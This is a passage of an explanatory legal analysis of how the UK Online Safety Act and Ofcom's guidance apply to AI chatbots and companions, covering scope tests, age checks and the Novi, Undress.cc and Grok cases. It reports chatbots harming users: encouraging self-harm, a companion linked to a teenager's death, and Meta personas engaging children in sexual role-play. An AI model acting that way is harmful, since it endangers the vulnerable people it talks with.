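# Ofcom's November 2026 findings on children's chatbot use and the Online Safety Act's reach over AI companions

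## AI companions, Ofcom and the Online Safety Act: the background

On 24 November 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, published *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, on its latest survey, and *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on AI companions. The survey found that children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. But the Online Safety Act 2023, under which Ofcom regulates online services, does not define AI companions and applies to a chatbot only if the service it is part of has certain functions.

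An AI chatbot is a service or feature that uses a generative AI model (one that creates text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt) to reply to a person in conversation. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, emotional support, romance or role-play. Ofcom's paper considers risks that may come from how a conversation develops over time rather than from any single message, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), a summary by Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online safety education group. The Bennett School at the University of Cambridge raised a similar worry in an October 2025 commentary. It accepted that the Online Safety Act covers companions that let users share content, but saw the real danger in designs that lead people to believe a chatbot cares about them.

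### The kinds of service

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks, but some users treat them as companions. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes a woman in Massachusetts who began using AI in 2023 for small jobs, such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she considered herself to be in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait. A child's use can shift in the same way within one sitting. Children of the Digital Age give the hypothetical example of a pupil who finishes a maths exercise with a chatbot and then asks it why a friend has stopped speaking to them.

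On other platforms, users make the characters. The best known is Character.AI, which two former Google researchers founded in 2021 and opened to the public in 2022. A user gives a character a name and a personality, and other users can then talk to it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining companion chatbot* that the platform had over 20 million monthly users and more than 18 million user-made characters by May 2026. The basic version is free.

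Dedicated companion apps offer a relationship as the product. Replika, one of the oldest, launched in 2017, after its founder had trained a model on the messages of a friend who had died. A more recent example is Joi, from the company Novi Ltd. It had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). (Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi's age checks in January 2026 and closed it on 31 July, as Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's timeline, records.)

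There are many smaller apps of this sort. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 that were earning revenue in mid-2025, 128 of them launched that year. A wider count by Deepsee.io, an advertising quality firm, found 4,346 companion apps in the app stores, of which 2,589, or 60%, had age ratings that made them accessible to minors. On Apple's store, 1,058 had the 4+ rating, which Apple reserves for apps with no objectionable material. Rijo, who reports both counts, notes that developers declare these ratings themselves, so the ratings are weak evidence that an app suits a child. They do show how easily a child with a phone can get such an app.

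Other chatbots are built into services that people already use for something else. In April 2025, according to The Independent, the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots and virtual personas would take part in romantic and even sexual role-play with users, including children. Some search engines also show AI summaries, such as Google's AI Overviews, on their results pages. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) distinguishes these summaries from AI search chatbots such as ChatGPT.

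ChatGPT therefore belongs in more than one of these groups, as do many of its rivals. A single product may search the web, help with homework or play a character, depending on what the user types. This overlap matters legally because a product's legal position depends on its functions and very little on how its maker describes it.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

The idea of an AI companion is much older than the current technology. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. People confided in it, which alarmed Weizenbaum. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a chatbot it presented as an empathetic friend, in China in 2014.

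Today's AI companions and assistants both run on large language models, which generate replies from the text they receive. They differ mostly in what developers put around the model. Rijo describes three layers: a persona definition, a memory store and a set of human-like cues.

A persona definition is a written description of a character, including its name, history and way of talking. The service sends this text to the model along with the user's messages, and the model replies in character. Role-play works the same way, with the user and chatbot building a scene together. A chatbot in character can contradict plain facts about the system. In *The Ticker Tape*, Andelka Phillips, a law academic at the University of Leicester, describes asking chatbots on several services in November 2026 whether they were human. An Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI replied "I am quite human, I assure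 you", while a chatbot on a service called Nastia answered that it was not quite human.

A language model does not by itself retain anything from one conversation to the next, so a companion service saves details from earlier chats and feeds them back in later. The chatbot may then bring up an exam that the user mentioned last week. Many companions also raise subjects unprompted, whereas a plain assistant only answers questions.

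Court documents filed in Texas in December 2024 listed the human-like cues on Character.AI: typing indicators, hesitations such as "um", pauses that imitate a person composing a message, and voices with tone and inflection. In Rijo's view, these cues make users more likely to mistake the output for a person's without improving the answers. Operators also have a commercial reason for such design. Fewer than 5% of users in the category pay for a subscription, so operators are under pressure to earn money from advertising, and they measure success by the depth and length of the relationship with the user.

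None of these features belongs to companions alone, which makes a legal definition hard to write. Two American states have tried. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, has a narrower test with three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

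- it retains information across sessions to personalise engagement;
- it asks unprompted questions about emotions, going beyond a direct response;
- it sustains an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A chatbot with a long memory that never asked an unprompted question about feelings would not meet New York's test, whereas California's depends on what the system is capable of. Both laws exclude customer service bots and systems marketed for efficiency or technical help. That exclusion is hard to apply to cases like the Massachusetts woman's, in which an assistant became a companion. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* calls this a "genuinely hard drafting problem" for UK regulators and refers them to a recommended practice on general-purpose AI that emulates empathy, published by the engineering standards body IEEE in June 2026.

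### How the Act is built

The Online Safety Act 2023 became law on 26 October 2023. Its stated purpose is to make regulated internet services safer for people in the UK, with a higher standard of protection for children than for adults. It requires the companies that provide these services to identify, mitigate and manage risks of harm from illegal content and activity, and from content and activity harmful to children.

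Parliament chose to define the regulated services by what people can do on them. The key definitions in Part 2 of the Act mention neither chatbots nor artificial intelligence, so a service that adds a chatbot stays within the rules if it was there before, and a new chatbot service comes within them only if it fits one of these descriptions:

- A user-to-user service is one on which a user can encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared.
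- A search service is one that is or includes a search engine, which lets a person search more than one website or database.
- The remaining type is a service that itself publishes or displays pornographic images, video or audio.

The definition of a user-to-user service is broad. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows users to share content, even if nobody uses that function and however small the proportion of shared content on the service. The provider does not have to be a British company. A user-to-user or search service has the necessary link with the UK if it has a significant number of UK users, if the UK is one of its target markets, or if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. Some services are exempt, such as those that offer only email or text messaging.

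Part 3 of the Act requires user-to-user and search services to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and, where children are likely to use the service, from content harmful to children. Part 5 covers services that publish pornography, and its main duty is to keep children out through highly effective age assurance (age checks that meet Ofcom's standard for correctly determining whether a user is a child). Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* explains that a service that fits several descriptions must meet the requirements for each, so a company can have duties under both Parts. Part 3 duties do not cover pornography that the provider itself publishes, which falls under Part 5.

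Ofcom confirmed in its December 2025 explainer, *AI chatbots and online regulation*, that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only with its individual user, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Many companion apps could be built this way.

The duties took effect in stages. In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* of November 2024, Ofcom expected the Part 5 duties to become enforceable around January 2025. For Part 3, Ofcom gave providers until 16 March 2025 to assess the risk of illegal content on their services, and from 17 March they had to act on it, for instance by removing illegal material quickly once they knew of it. The child protection duties followed on 25 July 2025. SCL's *Online age checks now enforced* (2025) notes that services have since had to use age checks to keep children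 away from pornography and from content on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Parliament set the duties in the Online Safety Act, and only Parliament can amend the Act or give ministers the power to do so. *Key online safety measures and status* (2025), a tracker by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the Act as a framework of duties that secondary legislation and codes of practice are meant to supplement.

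Secondary legislation here mostly means regulations, which a minister makes under a power in an existing Act. For example, regulations in force since 27 February 2025 set the thresholds that decide which services have additional duties. Ofcom often advises on such choices. It recommended to the Secretary of State that only providers with qualifying revenue of at least £250 million should pay the fees that fund online safety regulation, as a minister told Parliament in the debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Qualifying Worldwide Revenue) Regulations 2025* (2025). On a few technical matters, including how to calculate that revenue, the Act lets Ofcom make the regulations itself.

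Ofcom's larger task has been to write codes of practice, which recommend measures for meeting the duties. The law treats a provider that adopts these measures as complying with the related duty. A provider may choose other measures, but must then satisfy Ofcom that they meet the duty. Ofcom cannot bring a code into force alone. It submitted the children's code for user-to-user services to the Secretary of State on 24 April 2025, and the code came into force three months later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications implements Protection of Children Code of Practice*. Ofcom also publishes guidance and non-binding discussion papers, such as *Artificial Intimacy*.

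This work has taken up much of Ofcom's effort so far. In oral evidence to the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October 2026, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, said that the organisation had added 450 people for online safety and that they had spent a year and a half writing codes. He argued that Ofcom cannot move on to enforcement until a code exists, because it has nothing to measure a company's response against. If he is right, a new duty on AI companions would take time to have any effect, even after Parliament had passed it.

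Ofcom can demand information from providers, investigate them and fine them, but only over harms the Act covers. In its December 2025 explainer, Ofcom leaves any change to its powers to government and Parliament. Section 4 of the Act defines a regulated service. The version on the official legislation website includes all changes in force by 21 July 2026 and carries a notice that further changes may take effect later.

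When Ofcom thinks a provider has broken its duties, it first issues a provisional notice, to which the company can respond. The final penalty cannot exceed the one in that notice. Under Schedule 13 to the Act, the maximum is the greater of £18 million and 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue for its last complete accounting period, and any fine must be proportionate to the failure. Qualifying worldwide revenue includes only global revenue from the relevant parts of a firm's regulated services, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025).

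The 10% figure exceeds the fixed £18 million only when qualifying revenue passes £180 million. Dedicated companion apps earned far less than that in 2025. Appfigures put consumer spending across the whole category at $82 million for the first half of the year. The maximum fine for most of these companies is therefore £18 million, which could exceed a small developer's annual income. The percentage matters more for a company the size of Meta or Google.

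Fines may achieve little against a provider with no staff or assets in Britain. In such cases Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw their services from the provider. In the most serious cases it can ask for an order blocking UK access to the service, a sanction that RPC's *Ofcom rolls out implementation phases for compliance with the Online Safety Act* describes as a total ban.

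## 2024 to 2025: how Ofcom applied the Act to chatbots

### The open letter of November 2024

Ofcom first explained how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots in an open letter to companies that provide online services in the UK, published on 8 November 2024, before the Act's main duties were in force. Ofcom named two cases that had prompted the letter.

One case was the death of a 14-year-old boy in the United States. *Generative AI and chatbots*, a note on the letter by the law firm Wiggin, says he took his own life after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The chatbot was on Character.AI, according to MLex's *Generative AI providers in UK warned of responsibilities under Online Safety Act* (2024). Ofcom had learned of the other case only the week before. Users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of real people, including two dead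 British teenagers: Molly Russell, who died in 2017 after viewing self-harm material online, and Brianna Ghey, whom two other teenagers murdered in 2023. The Daily Telegraph first reported the clones, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Ofcom warns online platforms over generative AI tools*.

The cases are quite different legally. Users had made the clones and other users could find them, so the clones resembled posts on a social network. In the American case, the worry was what a chatbot wrote to one boy in private. Ofcom's letter covered the clones fairly fully but left much more room for argument about private replies.

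Ofcom presented the letter as a reminder of what the law already required. It wrote that a service with a chatbot is a user-to-user service if users can share the chatbot's text, images or videos with each other. A group chat in which several people talk to one chatbot is enough, whether the chatbot is the whole service or a small part of a larger one. A service is also user-to-user if people can create chatbots and make them available to others. Ofcom gave the example of tools for creating chatbots that imitate real or fictional people and submitting them to a library. Character.AI fits that description, though Ofcom did not name the company.

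Ofcom also said that the Act applies to AI-generated material that users share just as it does to material made by people. A deepfake used for fraud, wherever the user made it, counts in the same way as a fraudulent post that a person wrote. The letter then covered chatbots that search the web and chatbots that can generate pornography.

For companies within the Act, Ofcom pointed to measures in its draft codes of practice, such as naming a person accountable for compliance, removing illegal posts quickly and making it easy for users to complain. These measures suit platforms that host posts better than they suit chatbot conversations. Law firm Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) describes takedown and complaints systems as poorly tailored to chatbots and almost certainly insufficient.

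Ofcom's open letter sets out how the regulator reads the Act, but it is not legally binding, and a court could read the Act differently. Some lawyers still interpreted the letter broadly. Wiggin, for example, concluded that it left no room for doubt that generative AI systems and chatbot tools are within the Act's scope. That went too far, because Ofcom had listed the chatbots that the Act covers without discussing the rest.

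### The explainer of December 2025

Ofcom published an explainer on AI chatbots on 18 December 2025. By then there had been reports of chatbots encouraging people to harm themselves or take their own lives. Ofcom withdrew nothing from its earlier letter and referred readers to it for more detail. It added a list of three conditions, on sharing, searching and pornography, that a chatbot must meet to fall entirely outside the Act.

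Many standalone chatbots meet all three, according to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026). A developer can also read the list as a guide to which functions to leave out, though Ofcom presumably did not intend this.

### Three questions about a service

Taken together, the letter and the explainer give a test with three questions:

1. Can users share the chatbot's output with other users of the service, or talk to chatbots that other users made?
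2. Does the chatbot search more than one website or database?
3. Can it generate pornographic images, video or audio?

The Act covers a service if at least one answer is yes, the service has the necessary link with the UK, and no exemption applies. It makes sense to ask about pornography last, because Part 5 excludes pornography that users share with each other or that appears in search results, which Part 3 covers instead.

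Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a companion app is a user-to-user service only if users can share content through the app itself. Pasting a companion's reply into a messaging app does not count, because the sharing happens through the messaging app. A share button or a public feed inside the companion app would count. Winston Taylor points out that the user need not have meant to publish anything, citing conversations with Meta AI that became public.

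The Act exempts services on which users can communicate only by commenting on or reviewing the provider's own content. A companion app whose characters are all written by the company could therefore let users post reviews of them without taking on Part 3 duties.

Under Part 12 of the Act, a search engine must be able to search more than one website, but not necessarily all of them. A shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own catalogue is therefore not a search engine. In its letter, Ofcom gave an example of a tool that does qualify, a standalone AI tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. It also counted tools that add to or alter an existing search engine's results.

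**Pornography.** The Act defines pornographic content as material that it is reasonable to assume was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. Part 5 applies when the provider publishes or displays such material. Section 79 expressly includes, as published or displayed content, anything an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user sees it and however briefly. Under Part 12, whoever makes the tool available on the service has control over what it generates, so the company cannot say that the customer made the content.

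These provisions matter because they apply to a private exchange between one person and a chatbot, even when it involves no sharing or searching. Parliament foresaw this kind of use, at least for pornography.

Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, published in January 2025, applies those duties to AI tools designed to make pornography and to tools with other purposes that can still generate it. A provider whose tool has another purpose should find out whether it can generate pornography, and can stay outside Part 5 by preventing it from doing so. Ofcom suggests blocking certain words in prompts, using classifiers to detect and withhold pornographic output, removing pornography from the training data, and testing the safeguards by trying to defeat them. A ban in the terms of service is not enough, because it does not stop the tool from generating pornography.

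Part 5 of the Act applies to a service on which pornography "is published or displayed", but Ofcom describes it slightly differently, as covering tools that can produce pornography. The difference probably matters little for a tool with thousands of users, since somebody will try to make pornography with it. It could matter for a new service that no user has yet asked for pornography.

The test for a link with the UK is also slightly narrower than in Part 3, because a risk of significant harm to people in the UK is not enough by itself. But a small companion app may still meet the test. Ofcom says that a "significant" number of UK users need not be a large one, and that providers should err on the side of caution.

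### Are general assistants search services?

Under Ofcom's reading of the Act in the open letter, ChatGPT, Claude and other general assistants appear to be search services because they can search the web. Ofcom has been reluctant to say so of any particular product. In *The Era of Answer Engines*, it counts ChatGPT among AI search chatbots but expressly takes no view on whether a specific provider is a regulated search service.

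The Act covers an assistant that cannot generate pornography and offers no way to share content only if the assistant is a search service.

Lawyers have raised two main doubts, the first of which is about control. An assistant's developer may send queries to a search engine that another company runs, and under Part 12 a service does not "include" a search engine controlled by someone who does not control the rest of the service. Winston Taylor leaves open whether developers have enough control over the search function or merely use somebody else's. The Act identifies the provider of a search service as whoever controls the operations that let users make search requests and that generate the responses. An assistant's developer controls the box the user types into and the model that writes the answer, even if another company owns the index of web pages. That favours treating the developer as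 the provider, but a developer could reply that the other company does the actual searching.

The other doubt is whether the user makes the search. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, Rei-Anderson (2026), a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, notes that "search results" must respond to a search request made by the user. When a user asks an assistant a question in ordinary language, the software decides whether to search and what to search for. Rei-Anderson is not sure that the results then qualify.

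This seems the weaker of the two objections, at least where a user plainly wants information from the web. Part 3 of the Act defines "search" as search "by any means", including text, images and speech. Somebody who asks an assistant for today's advice on a medicine is searching in any ordinary sense. The objection is stronger if the user only mentions a bad day and the assistant looks something up without being asked.

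Winston Taylor also asks how to distinguish search from chat in a product that does both. It calls the Act's definition of a search engine somewhat circular, since it essentially describes something that lets a person search. The firm expects enforcement action or more guidance to settle these points. Until then, a cautious developer would assume that Ofcom's broad reading is right.

### Covered services and covered content

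Much of what a chatbot writes may fall outside the Act, even if the service is within it. Ofcom (2026) stated this most clearly in February, when it explained why it could not investigate the standalone Grok chatbot for creating illegal images. The Part 3 duties on illegal content and the protection of children apply to AI-generated material only if it is user-generated content or search content. Part 3 therefore does not regulate a one-to-one reply that involves neither searching nor sharing.

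The meaning of user-generated content is therefore crucial. Under section 55 of the Online Safety Act, a user must have generated the content on the service, or uploaded or shared it there, and another user must be able to encounter it by means of the service. The section then deals with software in two ways:

- Content still counts as the user's if the user made it with an automated tool. A picture that someone generates with AI and posts is that person's content.
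- A bot can itself count as a user, so that its posts are user-generated. This happens only if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the provider nor anyone acting for the provider controls it.

A company's own chatbot is therefore not a user of the company's service. Winston Taylor concludes that output from accounts the provider controls, whether run by software or people, is not user-generated content. The provider might mention such a chatbot in its risk assessment, but Part 3 requires it to address only risks arising from regulated user-generated content, so it is unclear what the provider must do about the chatbot's replies.

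Search content is what a person may encounter in search results or by clicking on them, except paid advertisements and the websites of recognised news publishers. The definition of search results covers content that the search engine presents in response to a request, and Winston Taylor notes that it is not confined to copies of other people's material. On that view, a summary that an AI model writes from several web pages can be a search result. Rei-Anderson reads the provision more narrowly and would limit it to what the chatbot finds through search. The difference matters when a chatbot retrieves harmless pages but adds something dangerous of its own.

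The main safety duties apply to content that meets these definitions only if it is also illegal or harmful to children. Illegality is difficult to judge for chatbot content because many offences require a state of mind, such as intent. The Act allows for content generated by a bot to amount to an offence but, as Winston Taylor explains, does not settle whose state of mind counts. The firm thinks intent is easier to attribute when a chatbot follows fixed rules than when its answers are hard to predict. The problem largely disappears for content harmful to children, because the test is how the content affects a child.

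Rei-Anderson sees a more basic mismatch between the Act and chatbots. The Act requires companies to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, which makes sense for a viral video but has little relevance to a message that one person reads. In Rei-Anderson's view, extending the Act to more chatbots would not by itself fix this.

### Pornography that consists only of words

Erotic role-play on companion apps is often text-only, and Part 5 of the Online Safety Act does not apply to it in that form. Section 79 excludes pornographic content that consists only of text, even if the text comes with an emoji or another symbol, or with a GIF (a short looping image) that is not itself pornographic.

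Ofcom's explainer could mislead readers on this point. In it, Ofcom places a chatbot outside the Act only if it "cannot generate pornographic content", and an explicit story can meet the Act's general definition of pornographic content. But the duty to check ages applies to a narrower class that does not include text. In a note to its 2024 letter, Ofcom had referred more precisely to pornography in image, video or audio form.

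Ofcom lists audio among the forms of pornography that Part 5 covers, so a companion that reads an erotic scene aloud could bring its provider within Part 5, while the same scene typed on the screen would not. Many companions offer both speech and text. The exclusion for text allows certain things to accompany it, but still images are not on that list, and the Act does not explain whether a character's ordinary portrait beside the chat "accompanies" each message.

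Part 3 has a similar exclusion. User-to-user services must give children the strongest protection from certain content, including pornography unless it consists only of words. A platform on which users share erotic text might still have duties if the text is illegal, or if it falls into the Act's residual category for content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Relying on that category would require a separate argument about harm, and the category would cover only text that counts as user-generated or search content.

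### Five illustrations

The examples below use hypothetical services with simple functions to show how the test works. They are not Ofcom rulings. Real products often combine these functions, so a provider can have the duties in more than one row.

| Service | Sharing or user-made chatbots? | Searches several sites? | Pornographic images, video or audio? | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
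| Library of user-made characters | Yes | No | No | User-to-user service, Part 3 |
| General assistant with live web search | No | Yes | No | Search service, Part 3, on Ofcom's reading |
| Text-only one-to-one companion | No | No | No | Outside |
| One-to-one companion that produces sexual images | No | No | Yes | Part 5 |
| Chatbot inside a social network | Yes | No | No | Part of a user-to-user service, Part 3 |

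#### A library of user-made characters

The platform is clearly a user-to-user service. When a user publishes a character, its name, picture and opening message are user-generated content, because other users see them. If someone published a character imitating a dead child, the platform would have to consider whether that material was illegal or harmful to children.

The status of the character's replies is more doubtful. In the open letter, Ofcom took the view that any text, images or videos such a chatbot creates are user-generated content. Rei-Anderson finds this questionable, because a reply that stays within a chat between one user and a bot probably does not meet the requirement that another user may encounter it.

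Ofcom did not explain its reasoning, but the Act offers some support. One could argue that the character's creator applies an automated tool that generates the replies, and that the person chatting is the "other user" who encounters them. But the creator did not write those replies and may never see them, and the platform's model produced them in answer to somebody else's messages. Oddly, this reading would also mean that a character is regulated for everyone except its creator, because no other user sees the replies when creators talk to their own characters.

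Alternatively, the character might count as a user, but only if the platform does not control it. That is hard to argue when the platform runs the model and can filter its output. The character must also interact with user-generated content. Private messages qualify as user-generated only if another user may encounter them, so using them to show that the character is a user would be circular.

Ofcom's later wording is more cautious. In its February 2026 statement, Ofcom described user-generated content as content that users share with each other, which fits private replies less well, but it has not withdrawn what it wrote in 2024. Whether private replies count as user-generated content matters for companions because the American boy's case concerned private replies on a platform of this kind.

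#### A general assistant with live web search

Suppose a teenager asks the assistant which foods contain iron, and it searches several health websites. On Ofcom's reading, the answer contains search content, and the provider has Part 3 duties over it. The teenager then asks why her friends have stopped inviting her out. The assistant replies without searching, and that reply is outside Part 3. The conversation may switch between the two kinds of reply many times without the teenager noticing.

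If the assistant also lets users share conversations with each other on the service, it becomes a user-to-user service that includes a search engine. The Act then covers the shared conversations too, but it still covers private ones only if the assistant searched.

#### A text-only one-to-one companion

This service is outside the Act, even if it offers erotic role-play. The Act does not require its provider to check ages, assess risks to children or have any procedure for a user who mentions suicide. Other laws, such as data protection law, still apply.

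Winston Taylor puts Replika in this position on sharing and compares it to a game whose players never meet. The firm contrasts Replika with Girlfriend GPT, where users can share characters.

A fairly small change could bring the companion within the Act. A group chat would make it a user-to-user service, and a web search function could make it a search service. But such changes would do little to regulate the private chats users already have with it. A share button, for example, would give the provider duties over what users share with each other, but not over those chats.

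#### A companion that produces sexual images

If the images are pornographic, the provider must use highly effective age assurance. Under section 81 of the Online Safety Act it must also keep a written record of its age checks, including how it took users' privacy into account, and publish a summary. Ofcom would treat it as a failure if any pornography were visible before or during the check.

However, the duty covers only the pornographic images, video and audio. As the Act is worded, a provider could put an age check in front of the image generator and leave the text chat open to children, including erotic text. It could also block pornographic images for everyone, and Part 5 would then no longer apply. Once the provider has effective age checks, Part 5 does not limit what an adult may generate in private.

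If users can post their images in a gallery for other users, those images become user-generated content and fall under Part 3 instead of Part 5. The provider must still use highly effective age assurance to keep pornography from children, unless it prohibits pornography for all users. Part 3 also requires the provider to deal with illegal images, which Part 5 does not.

#### A chatbot inside a social network

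A social network is a user-to-user service whether or not it has a chatbot. If a user asks the network's own chatbot for advice in a private window, the reply is not user-generated content. If the user then posts the reply, it becomes user-generated content, and the network must treat it like any other post. The same applies to an image that the chatbot makes and a user shares.

Who runs the chatbot also matters. If an outside developer runs an account that automatically replies to users' posts, the Act can treat the bot as a user and its public replies as user-generated content, because the network does not control the account. An identical account belonging to the network would not count as a user, a problem Winston Taylor raises about Meta's own accounts on Instagram. A public reply is still arguably covered when a user has summoned the chatbot to produce it, because the user has then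 applied an automated tool.

The network may also have Part 5 duties. Ofcom gives the example of a chatbot that can generate audio-visual content and is built into a social media service. If the chatbot produces pornography that only the user who requested it can see, Part 5 requires the provider to use age checks. If users can share the content on the network, Ofcom considers Part 3 more likely to apply.

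## 2026: the investigations that tested the Act

In January 2026 Ofcom opened two investigations into services with generative AI chatbots. The first, on 12 January, concerned the social network X and sexual images that people had made there with the Grok chatbot. The second, three days later, concerned Novi Ltd, the company behind the companion service Joi. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a note on both cases by the law firm Katten, describes a notable shift in Ofcom's enforcement towards AI. But Ofcom relied on existing duties about pornography and illegal content that apply to any social network or adult site. Neither case was about emotional dependence or bad advice.

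### Novi and Joi

Ofcom suspected that Novi did not have highly effective age assurance to keep children away from pornography on Joi. It was concerned that Novi might have failed to comply with sections 12 and 36 of the Online Safety Act (*Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance*, 2026). Section 12 sets out how user-to-user services must protect children. Section 36 covers the children's access assessment, in which a provider works out whether children are likely to use its service. The provider must keep a written record of this assessment.

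Ofcom used section 12, which is in Part 3 and applies only to user-to-user services, so it must have thought that people on Joi could encounter content from other users. If Joi had produced sexual images only for the person who asked for them, the age-check duty would have come from section 81, in Part 5. When it opened the case, Ofcom did not identify the feature that made Joi a user-to-user service.

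Age checks were also the easiest basis for a case. Ofcom already had a programme for enforcing them, which it began in January 2025 with Part 5 services and extended that July to services that allow user-generated pornography. In such a case, Ofcom has to show that the service allows pornography and that its checks would not reliably stop a child, but it does not have to prove that a chatbot harmed anyone. A case about a child's attachment to a companion would need evidence of harm and a legal duty that covered it.

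In June 2026 the Novi case was still open, and Ofcom's case page showed no provisional decision. Ofcom closed the case on 31 July, according to Reed Smith's timeline. A fine seems unlikely, because Ofcom would have had to issue a provisional decision, wait for Novi's response and reach a final decision within a few weeks. Ofcom has ended other age-check cases without a fine. It dropped its investigation of Trendio Ltd, which ran 11 pornography sites, after the company showed that it had taken steps in good faith before the deadline. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) also mentions closing cases because providers had taken steps to leave the UK market.

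### What counts as highly effective age assurance

Age assurance can mean age verification, which aims to establish a user's exact age, or age estimation, which aims to establish an approximate age or age range. Ofcom (2025) explained in a release on its enforcement programme that providers may use either or both. Under Part 12 of the Act, merely asking users to state their age counts as neither.

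Ofcom's guidance of January 2025 names seven methods that can be highly effective:

- **Photo-ID matching:** the user provides an identity document and a picture of their face, and software compares the two.
- **Facial age estimation:** software estimates the user's age from a picture or video of their face.
- **Open banking:** with the user's permission, their bank confirms that they are over 18.
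- **Mobile network checks:** the phone company confirms that the number has no child filter on it.
- **Credit card checks:** these work because card issuers in the UK require customers to be adults.
- **Digital identity services:** an app stores proof of age that the user has already provided and shares it on request.
- **Email-based estimation:** software looks at where else the user's email address has appeared, for example with a bank or a utility company.

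Providers may use other methods if they meet the same standard. Ofcom rejects self-declaration, such as ticking a box or entering a date of birth. It also rejects debit cards, since children can have them, and terms of service or warnings that forbid children to use the site. An app store's age rating would not help a provider either, because it describes the app, not the person using it.

Whichever method a provider chooses from the list, its own version must be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Technical accuracy is how well the method determines age in tests. Robustness is how well it works in real conditions, such as in a dark bedroom or when a child holds up a photograph of a parent. Reliability means that it gives consistent results and draws on trustworthy evidence. Fairness means that the provider avoids or minimises bias, such as a face scan making more mistakes with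 some skin colours than with others.

Ofcom has not set a maximum error rate for age checks, so a provider cannot tell from its error rate alone whether its check passes. A provider that uses facial age estimation can allow for errors by setting the threshold above 18, for example by asking anyone who appears to be under 25 for further proof.

Ofcom fined AVS Group Ltd, a pornography company, £1 million after deciding that what the company called age verification was not highly effective. It also gave AVS 72 hours to introduce a better system, with a penalty of £1,000 for each day after that. Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* records that AVS then adopted acceptable checks on all 18 websites under investigation. AVS did so before paying any of the fines, and it missed the payment deadline.

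Ofcom also appears to doubt age inference, in which software estimates a user's age from their activity on the service. *Ofcom investigates TikTok over 'serious doubts' its age checks work* (Young, 2026) reported in July on an investigation that casts doubt on the technique. The outcome could matter to companion providers because long personal conversations contain many clues to a user's age, and inference would let adults avoid showing a document or their face.

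### Undress.cc and the steps of an investigation

Before it opened the Novi case, Ofcom had fined another generative AI provider, Itai Tech Ltd. The company ran Undress.cc, a "nudification" site that altered photographs to make the people in them appear naked. Ofcom proceeded under section 81, in Part 5 of the Act, because the tool made an image for the user who requested it.

Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) gives a date for each step, so the case is a useful guide to the procedure.

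| Step | Section of the Act | Date in the Undress.cc case |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom opens an investigation | | 9 May 2025 |
| Ofcom sends a formal information notice | 100 | 24 June 2025 |
| Ofcom issues a provisional notice of contravention | 130 | 17 September 2025 |
| The provider may make representations | | Within 20 working days |
| Ofcom issues its final decision, called a confirmation decision | 132 | 20 November 2025 |
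| Ofcom publishes the decision and closes the case | | 15 January 2026 |

A provider must answer an information notice accurately, completely and on time. Itai Tech did not reply, so Ofcom widened the investigation to include that failure. The company sent the information only after the provisional notice, and Ofcom fined it £5,000 for the delay. The power to demand information would be especially important in a companion case, since an outsider cannot see private conversations or the instructions behind a character.

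Ofcom issues a provisional notice only if it finds reasonable grounds to believe that the provider broke its duties. The notice sets out the facts Ofcom relies on, the action it proposes and its reasons.

Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for having no effective age checks. In setting the amount, Ofcom took into account that the company had blocked UK internet addresses from the site shortly after the investigation began. Itai Tech paid both fines. Ofcom closed the case on the day it announced the Novi investigation, but it made no finding on whether Itai Tech now complied and said it would keep monitoring the site.

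Ofcom fined Itai Tech for breaching its section 81 duty to protect children from seeing pornography, not for undressing people in photographs. With good age checks, the site could have kept offering the same tool to adults. Blocking UK visitors also does little for a person in the UK whose picture someone abroad uploads.

Some cases end before Ofcom issues a provisional notice. In what Ofcom calls compliance remediation, it gives a company a last opportunity to make specific improvements before formal action. Snapchat went through this process after Ofcom twice found its assessment of illegal content risks inadequate, and it then raised all its risk ratings. A large platform might do the same to avoid a formal investigation into its chatbot.

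### X and Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies. It has an account on X, which Musk also controls, and xAI offers it as a standalone service too. In early January 2026, there were reports that people were using the X account to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children.

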